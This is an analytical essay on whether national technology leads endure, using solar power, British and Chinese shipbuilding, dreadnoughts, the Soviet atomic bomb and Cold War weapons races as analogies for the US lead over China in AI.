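# Historical analogies for the durability of national technology leads

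## What a national technology lead is, and how one is measured

A national technology lead is the gap between the most advanced country in a technology and the second most advanced. Britain once had such a lead in shipbuilding, and the United States had one in atomic weapons. The United States is now ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), with China second, and it restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China partly to preserve that lead. Whether the restrictions can succeed, and for how long, depends on what kind of lead it is.

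*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, asks whether an early lead in advanced AI limits itself or reinforces itself. A lead limits itself if rivals can catch up through their own research, copying, purchases or espionage. It reinforces itself if the leader can use its AI, or the money its AI earns, to pull further ahead. No national lead in AI has yet run its course, so people look for an answer in technologies whose leaders have already won or lost.

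Accounts of this history differ on whether technology leads last. A summary of the RAND work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, opens with the claim that history's commanding technological leads "have always eroded", and gives British machinery and American semiconductors as examples. *General-Purpose Technology and the Dominance of Nations* (Parameshwara and Gupta, 2025), written for the Observer Research Foundation in India, also starts from industrial Britain but concludes that early leaders build ecosystems that sustain themselves. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Parameshwara and Gupta also report that British supremacy was waning by the early 20th century, and a lead that lasts for generations and then ends can support either view. The claim that leads always erode is true whether they last five years or a hundred. A durable lead is better understood as one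 that lasts long enough to change what the leader or its rivals can do, and the term means little without a stated number of months or years.

In AI that number may be small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American AI company, argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, and that a lead of that size by 2028 would be enormously valuable. Anthropic sells the models whose lead it wants to protect, so it is not a neutral judge. Contributors to the legal and security publication Lawfare think American superiority in AI helps only at the margin. They also think the image of a race wrongly implies a finish line, and Anthropic agrees with them on that point.

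### Five meanings of a lead

People who say that a country leads in a technology may mean that it invented the technology first, makes the best version, produces the largest share of world output, has the greatest capacity to produce (the factories, equipment and trained people, whether or not they are all at work), or has adopted the technology most widely across its economy. One country can hold all five leads, but often does not.

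In solar power, for example, the leader in 2005 was American, Japanese or German, depending on whether one counts invention, output or adoption. Bell Labs, an American laboratory, made the first modern silicon solar cell in 1954 (MacroPolo, 2021). In 2005, American factories made 156 of the 1,656 megawatts of cells produced worldwide, a little over 9%, while Japanese producers made 46%, according to figures from the consultancy Solarbuzz reported in Shepard's *1,460MW of Photovoltaic Power Installed in 2005* (2006). Solarbuzz put Germany's new installations that year at 837 megawatts, which was 57% of the world market and eight times the American figure. Estimates vary, and IEMA's *Germany remains world leader in PV market* (2006) gives only 603 megawatts, but it too places Germany far ahead of Japan and the United States.

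About 85% of the world's solar equipment is now made in China, rather than in any of the three, according to Gregory Nemet, a historian of the industry, in Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. In Econbrowser's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet describes the technology as the work of the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China, in that order. Someone asking in 2005 how long the solar lead would last would have had to specify which lead they meant.

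A country can lead in producing a technology without leading in its use. In 2016, according to the International Federation of Robotics, Japanese suppliers could build 153,000 industrial robots a year and delivered 52% of the world's supply. But Japan's factories ranked fourth in robot use, with 303 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 631 in South Korea.

Which meaning matters depends on what the lead is for. A better fighter aircraft may decide a battle even if its maker has few of them, but a long war favors the country that can build the most. For national income, adoption usually matters more than invention, because a machine raises productivity where people use it. *Tech Edge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same distinction when it credits the United States with excellent frontier research but faults it for slow progress from laboratory to market and slow spread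 after that.

### Time lags and performance gaps

Even people who agree to talk about best performance use two different units. One is the time lag: how long the follower takes to reach a level that the leader has already reached. The other is the performance gap: how much better the leader's version is on a given day. The rate at which the frontier is moving connects them. If the best available version improves by a fraction *g* each year, and the follower is where the leader was *t* years ago, then

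leader's performance ÷ follower's performance = (1 + *g*)^*t*

Suppose the frontier improves by 10% a year and the follower is three years behind. The leader's technology is then about 33% better (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). If the frontier doubles every year, the leader's technology is eight times as good (2 × 2 × 2). Conversely, a leader whose product is twice as good is one year ahead if the frontier doubles every year, and more than seven years ahead if it improves by 10% a year.

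A lag in years can therefore shrink while the performance gap grows. If a follower cuts its lag from three years to one while the frontier speeds up from improving 10% a year to doubling every year, the leader's advantage grows from 33% to 100%. This matters when someone applies a lag from an old, slow technology to a new, fast one, because a three-year lead in computer chips is a much larger advantage than a three-year lead in ship design.

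The phrase "three years behind" can also mislead. It means that the follower is now where the leader was three years ago, but the follower may improve faster or slower than the leader did. With the same 33% gap, if the follower improves by 20% a year while the leader continues at 10%, the follower reaches the leader's present level in a little over a year and a half. Because the leader keeps improving in that time, the follower draws level only after about three years and three months. If the follower also improves at 10%, it reaches each level three years after the leader did and never catches up.

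The formula also assumes that performance has a scale on which "twice as good" makes sense. Test scores often have no such scale. On an exam with a ceiling of 100, the same six-month lag might mean a gap of fifteen points while scores are climbing and one point when both sides are near the top. This is one reason why descriptions of the American lead in AI can sound so different when all of them could be right. Futurism quotes a Stanford report that put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the lead at six to nine months in models and about sevenfold in compute, the computing power that trains and runs them.

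### General-purpose technologies and leading sectors

The choice of historical case depends on what kind of technology AI is. Many economists class it as a general-purpose technology, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. In the theory, much of the gain comes from the further inventions. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved some fuel, but the larger gain came when engineers redesigned factories around a small motor on each machine.

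Later writers have added to the list, not always improving it. One group of economists added the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject this because electricity, which everyone accepts as a general-purpose technology, competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s. They also observe that these technologies tend to look narrow and specialised at the start. A government choosing what to support therefore cannot identify them as surely as historians can afterwards. Loose use of the label adds to this difficulty. Parameshwara and Gupta, for example, apply it to satellite navigation, which many industries use but few have reorganised themselves around.

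A technology can be important without being general-purpose. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whose theory of how great powers rise rests on this distinction, told the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2024) that electric vehicles are one example. Their only use is transport, so a country could dominate their production without changing much of the rest of its economy.

An older school of thought looks for that kind of dominance. It holds that a country becomes the leading economy by controlling a new, fast-growing industry, called a leading sector. Modelski (2012), a proponent, argues in *Kondratieff (K-) Waves in the Modern World System* that new industries arrive in waves of 50 to 60 years, that each wave starts mostly inside one country, and that two waves make up one period of world leadership. He assigns cotton and iron, followed by railways, to Britain, and electric power and steel,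 followed by electronics, oil and cars, to the United States. He adds that the country where the first wave of each pair began has been the next to lead.

The scheme is hard to refute, which is a weakness. It goes back a thousand years to Song China, and its leading sectors include pepper, Guinea gold and a "fiscal framework". Because the category is so broad and Modelski calls the dates approximate, it is easy to match sectors to powers. Modelski cites a data-based test, but it covers only one power, Portugal.

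Electric power appears on both lists, so the same history can support either theory. Someone who treats it as a leading sector would look at which country's firms made the generators and held the export market, while someone who treats it as a general-purpose technology would look at how many factories in each country ran on it, and how soon. A country might do well on one measure and badly on the other, and the two theories would then imply different conclusions about whether it had a lead worth worrying about.

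### Tacit knowledge, learning by doing and diffusion

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Without it, a rival that obtains the blueprints, or even the machines, may still fail to make the product. This protects a leader as long as its skilled people stay, but rivals can fairly easily hire them. In PBS Wisconsin's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet describes solar know-how that was in no report or journal and that engineers took with them when they moved between countries. Australians went to the United States, Germans went to China, and Chinese students trained in Australia and returned home to start companies.

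Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost, or in labour per unit, as a producer's total past output grows. Economists often describe it as a fixed percentage for each doubling of that total. If the figure is 20%, and a leader has made 800 units and a follower 100, the leader is three doublings ahead and the follower's unit cost is nearly twice the leader's. If each then makes another 800, the leader has doubled its total while the follower has multiplied its own by nine, and the follower's unit cost is only about 20% higher. Learning by doing therefore protects a leader that keeps outproducing its rivals, but gives little protection to one that only started first. It gives even less if the follower can learn from the leader's experience, because the follower then starts with some of the cost reduction already made.

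Diffusion, the spread of a technology among users, can narrow or widen a lead. Diffusion between countries brings a technology to the leader's rivals, which tends to narrow the lead. Diffusion within a country takes it from the first few firms to the rest of the economy, and if that happens faster in the leading country, its lead in adoption grows. A rival laboratory may match the leader's best AI model within months while the rival's hospitals, banks and factories take years longer to put such models to use, or the reverse.

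### The kinds of evidence

Current measurements of AI, such as test scores, release dates and chip counts, can establish how large the lead is and whether it has been growing, but they cover only a few years and include no lead that has ended. Formal models are based on assumptions instead of records. Sytsma's model tracks separate gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between a leader and a follower. A model of this kind can show the conditions under which a lead would shrink or grow, but other evidence is needed to determine whether those conditions hold.

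Cross-country statistics cover many technologies and countries, so they can show how long technologies usually take to spread and whether that time has changed. They are more informative about the average country than about the contest between the top two, which is the subject of most of the argument about AI. Data on weapons races, which record how many years passed before a rival matched each new weapon, are closer to that contest. They show the typical lag and how much it varies, in a field where governments will do almost anything to catch up.

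A natural experiment helps show what causes a lead to last. In such a case, an event such as a blockade or the seizure of patents changes access to a technology for some producers but not others, and the difference between the two groups afterwards is a fair estimate of what access was worth in that place and period. Comparing a few countries that faced the same new technology can suggest why one used it better than another, but with so few countries, several explanations will usually fit. Industry histories have the same weakness more severely, and Cave and colleagues rightly warn that the order of events does not establish what caused what. Yet a good industry history follows a single lead from beginning to end, including prices, wages and the decisions of particular firms, and can show the steps by which a leader lost its place.

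## Shipbuilding: how Britain kept its lead, and how it lost it

Merchant shipbuilding has changed leaders five times since the 17th century, and ship registers make most of the changes easy to date. The leader here is the country whose yards build the most tonnage.

The Dutch led first, but in the 18th century they failed to keep pace with better sailing ship designs. By about 1850 the cheapest builders were American, because they had good timber close at hand. Iron hulls and steam engines then gave the lead to Britain, which had cheap coal and iron, and skilled workers who earned less than American ones. Japan overtook Britain in 1956, South Korea overtook Japan around 2000, and China overtook both in 2009. In the table below, the Dutch and American figures come from Brian Potter's essay *How the UK Lost Its Shipbuilding Industry* (2025), the British and Japanese ones from Edward Lorenz's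 *Towards a Theory of British Economic Decline* (1990), and the Korean one from Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur's *Industrial Policy Implementation* (2025).

| Leader | Approximate period | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 17th century | Ships 40–50% cheaper than English ones |
| United States | Mid-19th century | Wooden ships 20–25% cheaper than British ones |
| Britain | 1860s to 1956 | 75% of world output in 1892–99, about 60% until 1914 |
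| Japan | 1956 to about 2000 | 39% of world exports in 1961–65, against Britain's 4.5% |
| South Korea | About 2000 to 2009 | 39% of world output in 2006–13 |
| China | Since 2009 | More than half of world output by the mid-2020s |

By these dates, Britain led for about ninety years, Japan for about forty-five and South Korea for about ten. Three cases are too few to show that leads are getting shorter, and China has already led for longer than South Korea did. The British period has two gaps, because American yards briefly outbuilt British ones in each world war.

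Britain's share of world shipbuilding peaked at 82% in 1892, according to Maritime UK's *In defence of commercial shipbuilding*. Lorenz attributes its fall to 60% by about 1900 to new yards in the United States and continental Europe, most of which were protected from foreign competition. But in the export markets that remained open, Britain still had 80% of the business in 1913.

### Why the lead outlived cheap metal

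Cheap metal explains how Britain took the lead, but its advantage in the price of metal largely disappeared after 1890, and it still remained the largest builder for most of the next 65 years. Hanlon (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding*, asks why. American yards may have had some other handicap, such as high wages, that would have held them back whoever their rivals were. Or Britain's head start may have kept them from winning the orders that would have given them experience. Simply comparing Britain with the United States cannot show which explanation is right, because Britain would have stayed ahead under either one.

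To test why North American yards were slow to switch from wood to metal, Hanlon compares two groups of them, as he also does in an earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Comparative Advantage in International Shipbuilding* (2017). Yards on the Atlantic coast competed with British builders, but yards on the Great Lakes did not, because the canals between the lakes and the ocean were too small for large ships. Both groups should have been slow to switch if the cause was a handicap that all North American yards shared, but only the Atlantic yards should have been slow if the cause was British competition.

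The evidence comes from one British and one American ship register, whose records Hanlon's *Shipbuilding Register Data for 1870, 1889 and 1912* (2023) makes public. They show where tens of thousands of ships from Britain, Canada and the United States were built. In 1870 British yards still had much cheaper metal. By 1889 that advantage had nearly disappeared, and by 1912 it had been gone for about twenty years.

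The lake yards switched to metal, but the Atlantic yards, which had been among the world's best at building in wood, struggled to do so. Hanlon concludes that a temporary cost advantage had given Britain a lasting lead.

Some of the lake yards' success may have had nothing to do with shelter from Britain, because they were closer to the new iron mines and had steady demand for ships to carry the ore. But American law reserved coastal trade for American-built ships, which gave the Atlantic yards in the United States some shelter too. Without it they would probably have done even worse. We can therefore be more confident that shelter helped than about how much it helped.

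In Hanlon's account, the advantage of British yards was their pool of skilled workers. Workers learned to shape and rivet iron plates on the job, and few Americans had done this work. Hanlon (2018), in *Skilled Immigrants and American Industrialization*, used census records to find out who worked at Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, an Atlantic yard that did succeed in building metal ships. In its early years the yard depended on skilled immigrants, mainly from Britain, and native-born workers gradually replaced them.

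Individual workers could take their skills overseas, but a whole shipbuilding district was much harder to move. Britain had two main districts, each with 40 to 45 firms. Workers moved between yards as orders rose and fell, and their unions helped them travel and supported them when they were out of work. A riveter who lost his job in one British yard could look for another nearby, while one who had emigrated to Virginia had far fewer employers to choose from, which probably made emigrating less attractive.

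Lorenz reports that in 1900 British yards built 15.2 tons of shipping per worker, compared with 11.6 in the United States, 6.3 in Germany and 4.7 in France. The comparison with the United States is rough because the American figure includes warships and the British one does not. British yards achieved this output with less machinery than their rivals.

### How the craft system became a handicap

The same workforce explains much of the decline. In a British yard, a squad of skilled men would contract for a job such as a row of plates, organise the work themselves and supervise their own helpers, so the yard needed few managers and did little planning. This suited a business in which orders came in booms and slumps and each ship was different. A yard that could hire and dismiss skilled men at short notice survived a slump more easily than one with expensive equipment to pay for. Potter cites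 a large modern yard at Dalmuir in Scotland, which closed in 1929 because it could not cover its overheads. More elaborate management did not help foreign rivals much. When French builders tried to time each task and plan the work from above, managers at one yard had to redo most of their measurements for every new contract.

After the Second World War these conditions reversed. Demand grew quickly and, by the standards of the industry, steadily. More of it was for oil tankers, whose long flat surfaces suited prefabrication. Workers could weld standard panels together in a shed and then join them into a hull. Shipowners also began to accept standard designs. A yard could now afford machinery and planners, and could give less skilled workers the same task repeatedly. At the Eriksberg yard in Gothenburg, Swedish managers calculated that 60% of the cost of building a ship went on moving people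 and materials. They reorganised the yard so that each team stayed in one place and the work came to it.

Lorenz argues that nobody, including the Swedes, foresaw how the market would change. Continental yards had adopted detailed planning decades earlier because they were short of skilled men. Both they and the British carried on as before after the war, but the market had changed in favour of the continental yards. Between 1947 and 1957 world output rose by more than 300% and British output by 18%, and Britain's share of the world total fell from 57% to 17%.

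Luck can explain why Britain was badly placed in 1950, but not why its yards had still not caught up in 1965. Lorenz attributes this failure to distrust, and his best evidence is a dispute over welding. By the early 1930s British employers expected welded hulls to replace riveted ones. In 1932 they proposed a new trade of shipwelder, with its own training outside the existing unions. A qualified welder would earn 60 shillings a week, the standard skilled wage, and a trainee would start at 41.

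The unions saw the employers' plan as a scheme to replace skilled men with cheap trainees, and rejected it. When the employers went ahead anyway in 1934, members of the Boilermakers Society, the most powerful of the unions, went on strike in three shipbuilding districts, and the firms gave way. By the early 1940s the Boilermakers controlled hull welding. The unions' suspicion was reasonable, because employers dismissed men in every slump and a monopoly on certain tasks was the men's main protection. But it made any reform look like a trick, even one that would have helped both sides.

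The employers tried again in 1962 and failed again. The unions accepted more flexible work in return for greater job security only in the second half of the 1960s, after several major yards had closed. In Lorenz's view, only the closures made the employers' case believable, so agreement could not come until it was too late to save the industry.

Potter accepts most of this. Work was divided between unions in such a way that in some yards it took three men from three unions to change a light bulb. But Potter also faults the owners. Many yards were small family firms that paid out their profits as dividends instead of investing them. Owners expected the boom to end, as earlier booms had, and thought their foreign rivals would be left with expensive yards and no orders. Many British yards also had no room to expand, because cities had grown up around them.

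### Could Britain have stayed ahead?

An older explanation blames the character of British businessmen, who supposedly looked down on trade or had grown complacent after a century of success. Lorenz objects that this does not explain why some British industries declined and others did not. Some economists reply that the businessmen did as well as anyone could, given the costs they faced. Lorenz thinks this also explains too little, because it takes for granted the arrangements, such as the craft system, that the industry failed to change.

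Other explanations concern causes outside the yards. A statement from Newcastle University (2017) gives several causes, including globalisation and the loss of Britain's "imperial core home market". Britain's share of world shipping tonnage fell from 45% in 1900 to 16% in 1960, and shipbuilders could do little about that. But they also lost much of their business with the British shipowners who remained. British yards supplied 97% of the new tonnage in the British fleet in 1951–55, but only 26% in 1966–70. When the government asked shipowners why they were buying abroad, the main answers were price, delivery dates and credit.

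The government's reluctance to support commercial yards, cited in The Conversation's *Shipbuilding in Britain*, cannot fully explain the decline, because the government did eventually spend heavily. Between 1967 and 1972 it gave shipbuilders almost £160 million and encouraged 27 of them to merge into 12 groups. Much of the money went on covering losses, and nearly 40% of ships were a month late. In 1977 the government nationalised almost the whole industry, whose output fell by nearly 90% between 1975 and 1985. Modern equipment did not solve the problem either. Harland and Wolff in Belfast rebuilt its yard for the largest tankers and still lost money with a full order book. These failures support Lorenz's emphasis on organisation, though they do not show what the same money might have done in 1950.

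Potter doubts that any reform would have saved British shipbuilding in the end, because the industry was moving to countries with cheaper labour. Sweden is the best evidence for this. Its large yards were well organised but still closed, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, so good organisation was not enough to save European shipbuilding. In 1960–65, according to figures in Lorenz, Swedish yards needed 82 hours of labour for a standardised ton of ship, compared with 70 in Japan, 155 in West Germany and 187 in Britain. Sweden was not a low-wage country, so cheap labour cannot explain why Britain fell behind it. Judging by Sweden, better management might have kept Britain a major builder for another twenty years, but probably not the leader, since Japan was ahead of Sweden too.

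### The Liberty ships and the lead America did not keep

Many of the methods that left British yards behind came from the United States. During the Second World War, American yards welded together prefabricated sections to build more than 2,000 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels based on a British design. Because the yards kept building the same ship, economists adopted them as a standard example of learning by doing. Wartime figures seemed to show that the labour needed for each ship fell by 12 to 24% every time a yard doubled its total output. Lorenz quotes a more modest estimate for standard ships in general, with labour productivity rising by 20 to 30% over the first four or five ships. This is equivalent to about 8 to 12% less labour per ship for each doubling of output.

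The economist Peter Thompson later checked the wartime figures against records in the US National Archives. His 2001 study, as Barwick and colleagues summarise it, attributes half of the apparent learning to capital expansion. The yards had kept adding equipment, and earlier writers had credited the resulting gains to experience. Thompson also found that the yards had gained some of their speed by letting quality fall. A few welded ships broke in two, which did not encourage British owners to switch from rivets to welding.

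The correction means that experience protects a leader much less. In the earlier example, the leader is three doublings ahead and saves 20% with each doubling. If only half of that saving comes from experience, the follower can buy the equipment that accounts for the other half, and would then need about 40% more labour per ship than the leader instead of nearly twice as much.

Forgetting what its yards had learned looks more like a consequence of America's retreat from shipbuilding than the reason it lost its lead. Some earlier studies had found rapid forgetting, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the rate was much lower than those studies had reported, and may have been zero. These estimates are for yards that were still operating, and a yard that closes and loses its workforce presumably forgets a good deal.

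The main cause was that American yards, though fast, built cargo ships that cost more than similar British ones. A government at war would pay the difference, because German submarines were sinking ships faster than the Allies could otherwise replace them, but a shipping company in peacetime would not. Much the same had happened in the First World War. *Why Can't the US Build Ships*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, reports that four government yards built as much tonnage in the second half of 1918 as the whole world had built in an average year before the war. Those ships cost nearly three times as much as British ones.

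When the government stopped ordering ships, the United States led in speed and production methods but had few customers. Its methods also spread to Japan in the 1950s, where builders improved them. Between 1958 and 1964, Japanese yards cut the labour needed for a given tonnage by 60%.

The United States now builds well under 1% of the world's merchant tonnage. The Jones Act requires ships that carry goods or people between American ports to be built in the United States, which guarantees American yards some work. The Conversation credits the law with preserving strategic skills, but also says protection has made American yards uncompetitive abroad.

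### What China's subsidies bought

Around 2000 China built less than 10% of the world's ships. In 2006 its government named shipbuilding a strategic industry and began to subsidise it heavily. It did not publish the amounts, so Barwick and colleagues had to infer them. They estimated what it cost Chinese firms to build ships, expand and open new yards before and after the policy began, and treated the unexplained fall in costs as subsidy. This method would also count any other unexplained saving as subsidy. But one part of their estimate, a subsidy worth 14 to 18% of the price of a ship in 2006–08, is close to what Barwick's co-author Kalouptsidi had found earlier with a different method. Her *Detection and Impact of Industrial Subsidies* (2014) concluded that government help had cut Chinese yards' costs by 13 to 20%.

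Total support for 2006–13 comes to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half of what Chinese yards earned from selling ships in those years. About 431 billion yuan helped new yards open, for example through cheap coastal land, while 156 billion went towards the cost of building ships and 37 billion towards investment.

The economists simulated the industry with and without the subsidies. They found that the subsidies reduced South Korea's market share from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. The simulation includes only China, Japan and South Korea, so China's share must have risen from about 29% to about 41%, which fits the 42% increase reported in the paper. Each percentage point of market share therefore cost about $7.6 billion. About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Korean and Japanese yards would have built, and the other 30% added to the world's supply.

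The policy was a poor investment, returning 18 cents of long-run profit to Chinese yards for every dollar of subsidy. Subsidies for new yards were the most wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient firms. In the simulation, 143 yards opened with subsidies and 64 without. Support for production and investment did better because it favoured large, efficient yards, and it raised the industry's revenue by about $1.53 for each dollar spent.

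China may have gained in other ways. Barwick and colleagues roughly calculate that the additional ships lowered freight rates by 6% and increased China's trade by $144 billion a year, but they do not estimate how much better off this made the country. *China’s hidden shipbuilding subsidies and their impact on its industrial dominance*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of research on the same policy, describes the benefits to shipping as minimal. Military shipbuilding also grew severalfold, much of it at state-owned yards that build merchant ships as well. If the government only wanted to lead the industry, it succeeded within three years, though few other governments would have spent as much to do so.

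Barwick and colleagues also looked for learning by doing and found none. Chinese yards' costs tended to rise as their cumulative output grew. The likely reason is that shipbuilders have known for decades how to build tankers and bulk carriers (ships for dry cargo such as ore and grain). Korean and Japanese yards had far more experience than Chinese ones but still lost ground, especially in bulk carriers, where their cost advantage was smallest.

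Hanlon found that around 1900, when metal shipbuilding was still fairly new, American yards with access to affordable metal could not catch up because they lacked experienced workers. A century later, Chinese yards with little experience caught up quickly because they had money. One plausible explanation is that experience protects a leader less as a technology matures, but two studies with different methods are limited evidence for this.

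### What the history of one industry can and cannot show

Britain's lead in shipbuilding lasted for more than sixty years after its metal stopped being cheaper, so a lead can outlast its original cause. The record of British, Japanese and Korean yards suggests that even extensive experience does not make a leader safe.

Shipbuilding alone cannot show how long a technology lead typically lasts. Its five changes of leader are not independent tests, because they happened in one industry and each country's rise was part of another's fall. Shipbuilding is also famous partly because Britain lost its lead, and someone who chose an industry whose first leader is still ahead would draw the opposite lesson. More than one explanation fits Britain's decline, because the comparison with Sweden only roughly separates Lorenz's account of distrust from Potter's doubts about labour costs.

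Shipbuilding was also not a general-purpose technology. Shipyards used several, including steam power and electricity, but were not the source of them. Barwick and colleagues looked for benefits to other Chinese industries, such as steel, and found little. Shipbuilding is closer to a leading sector. People sometimes cite it as a warning about artificial intelligence, but it is evidence about who makes a product, not about who uses it. When British yards fell behind, British shipowners bought modern ships from foreign yards, often for less than they would have paid at home.

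## Warships, atomic bombs and other weapons: how soon rivals matched them

In 1906, when Britain still led the world in merchant shipbuilding, the Royal Navy introduced a battleship that made the rest of its fleet obsolete. HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships had carried four and a mixture of smaller ones. It used steam turbines instead of piston engines and was about three knots faster than its predecessors. Having heavy guns of a single size also helped at long range, because gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed and no longer had to guess which kind of gun had made each splash. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019) credits the ship with the firepower of two or three older battleships.

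Britain had the most battleships, so it had the most to lose from the all-big-gun battleship, which made existing ones obsolete. But other navies were about to build the new type anyway. The political scientist Robert Farley points out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that Japan and the United States thought of it before Britain did but built theirs more slowly.

Britain's lead in battleship design lasted about three years. It commissioned the *Dreadnought* in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first ship of the type 34 months later, in October 1909, and the United States followed in January 1910. Brazil had one by April 1910, bought from a British yard in Newcastle.

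Germany could have been quicker. Its navy had known of the idea since 1903 but kept drawing up old-fashioned designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the building programme, also held back research on turbines because he feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition that paid for the fleet. Even so, German firms were making modern turbines without foreign help by 1910–11. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, according to Gilli and Gilli. Hit rates also depend on training and visibility, but a large gap in technology would probably have produced a larger difference.

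Britain's lead in numbers lasted much longer. At Jutland, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16. Britain had more yards that could build such ships. Unlike Britain, Germany also had to maintain a large army, and it cut its naval budget as war with France and Russia became more likely. After Jutland the German battle fleet seldom left port, and the British blockade of Germany continued. Britain's numerical lead therefore still limited what Germany could do, even though German ships were by then as good as British ones.

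### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union followed 49 months later, on 29 August 1949.

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime research, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. After the war General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said it would take the Soviets fifteen to twenty years, partly because he thought they had too little uranium ore. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

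The Soviet Union had help building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. The American government also published the Smyth Report in August 1945, which explained in general terms how the project had produced its uranium and plutonium. A Russian translation soon followed. The report contained no blueprints, but Soviet scientists could learn from it which methods were worth trying. They already knew from the destruction of Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

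The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Even with the stolen information, it had to obtain uranium and build reactors and plants to extract plutonium, which took most of the four years between the first American test in 1945 and its own in 1949.

### Why four years did not bring control of the Soviet Union

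For most of its monopoly the United States had few atomic bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. Each was roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. A team of technicians needed about two days to assemble one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. These were propeller aircraft, and they would have had to fly across the Soviet Union, which was beginning to equip itself with jet fighters.

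The Soviet Union could also have retaliated without atomic weapons, by sending its army into Western Europe. The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviets from tightening their control over Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in June 1948. It may have made Soviet leaders more cautious. For example, they did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, though fear of a conventional war could also explain that.

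Some people at the time thought the United States could do more with its advantage. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Participants in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion, disagree about what the United States could have achieved. One suggests that it could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, replaced them quickly while its enemy was in disarray, and then dominated the world. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third thinks that even a 50% chance of world domination would not have tempted the American government if the alternative was destruction, though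 it might tempt someone who cared less about risk.

The stockpile figures weaken the case for the plan to attack early. The United States added only four bombs between mid-1946 and mid-1947, too slow a rate to replace used bombs quickly. The case for attacking was stronger in 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. The American monopoly had ended by then, but the advantage in usable weapons was far larger than during the monopoly. As with battleships, the lead in numbers lasted longer than the lead in design. The United States still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs cannot fully explain its restraint.

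### Six races in months

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of six strategic technology races, including the race for the atomic bomb. Bostrom, a philosopher, used the table to see how far ahead the leaders of earlier races had been, because he wanted to know whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world. The lags below run from one country's first successful test or flight to the next country's, except those for multiple warheads, which run between deployments.

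| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 |
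| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 60 |

The lags range from under a month to about five years, with a median of one year. These figures depend on what counts as a match. The Soviet Union tested a device in August 1953, but did not test a full hydrogen bomb of the American kind until November 1955. The first American in space flew for only fifteen minutes, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962. Using the later dates lengthens these two lags to 37 months and 10 months, and raises the median to 26 months.

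These dates also mark first successes, which can be a poor guide to strength. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile more than a year before the United States did. American officials expected it to have hundreds by the early 1960s, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four missiles ready to fire, compared with about forty American ones.

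Bostrom chose the cases for their strategic importance, and they are not a fair sample of technologies or even of weapons. All six come from the nuclear and space programmes of two superpowers, each spending enormous sums to keep up with the other. The cases are also not independent, because versions of a single Soviet rocket served as the missile and launched the satellite and the first human spaceflight. Other cases would give a different range. The United States put its F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005, and China became the first rival with a stealth fighter in service in 2017. That twelve-year lag is more than twice the longest in the table.

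### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that weapons spread more slowly when adopting them takes more money or more reorganisation. He set out the theory in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The money needed depends mainly on the cost of each unit and is lower if the technology also has civilian buyers. The reorganisation may involve different training and tactics, and it may threaten the standing of officers who built their careers on the old weapon.

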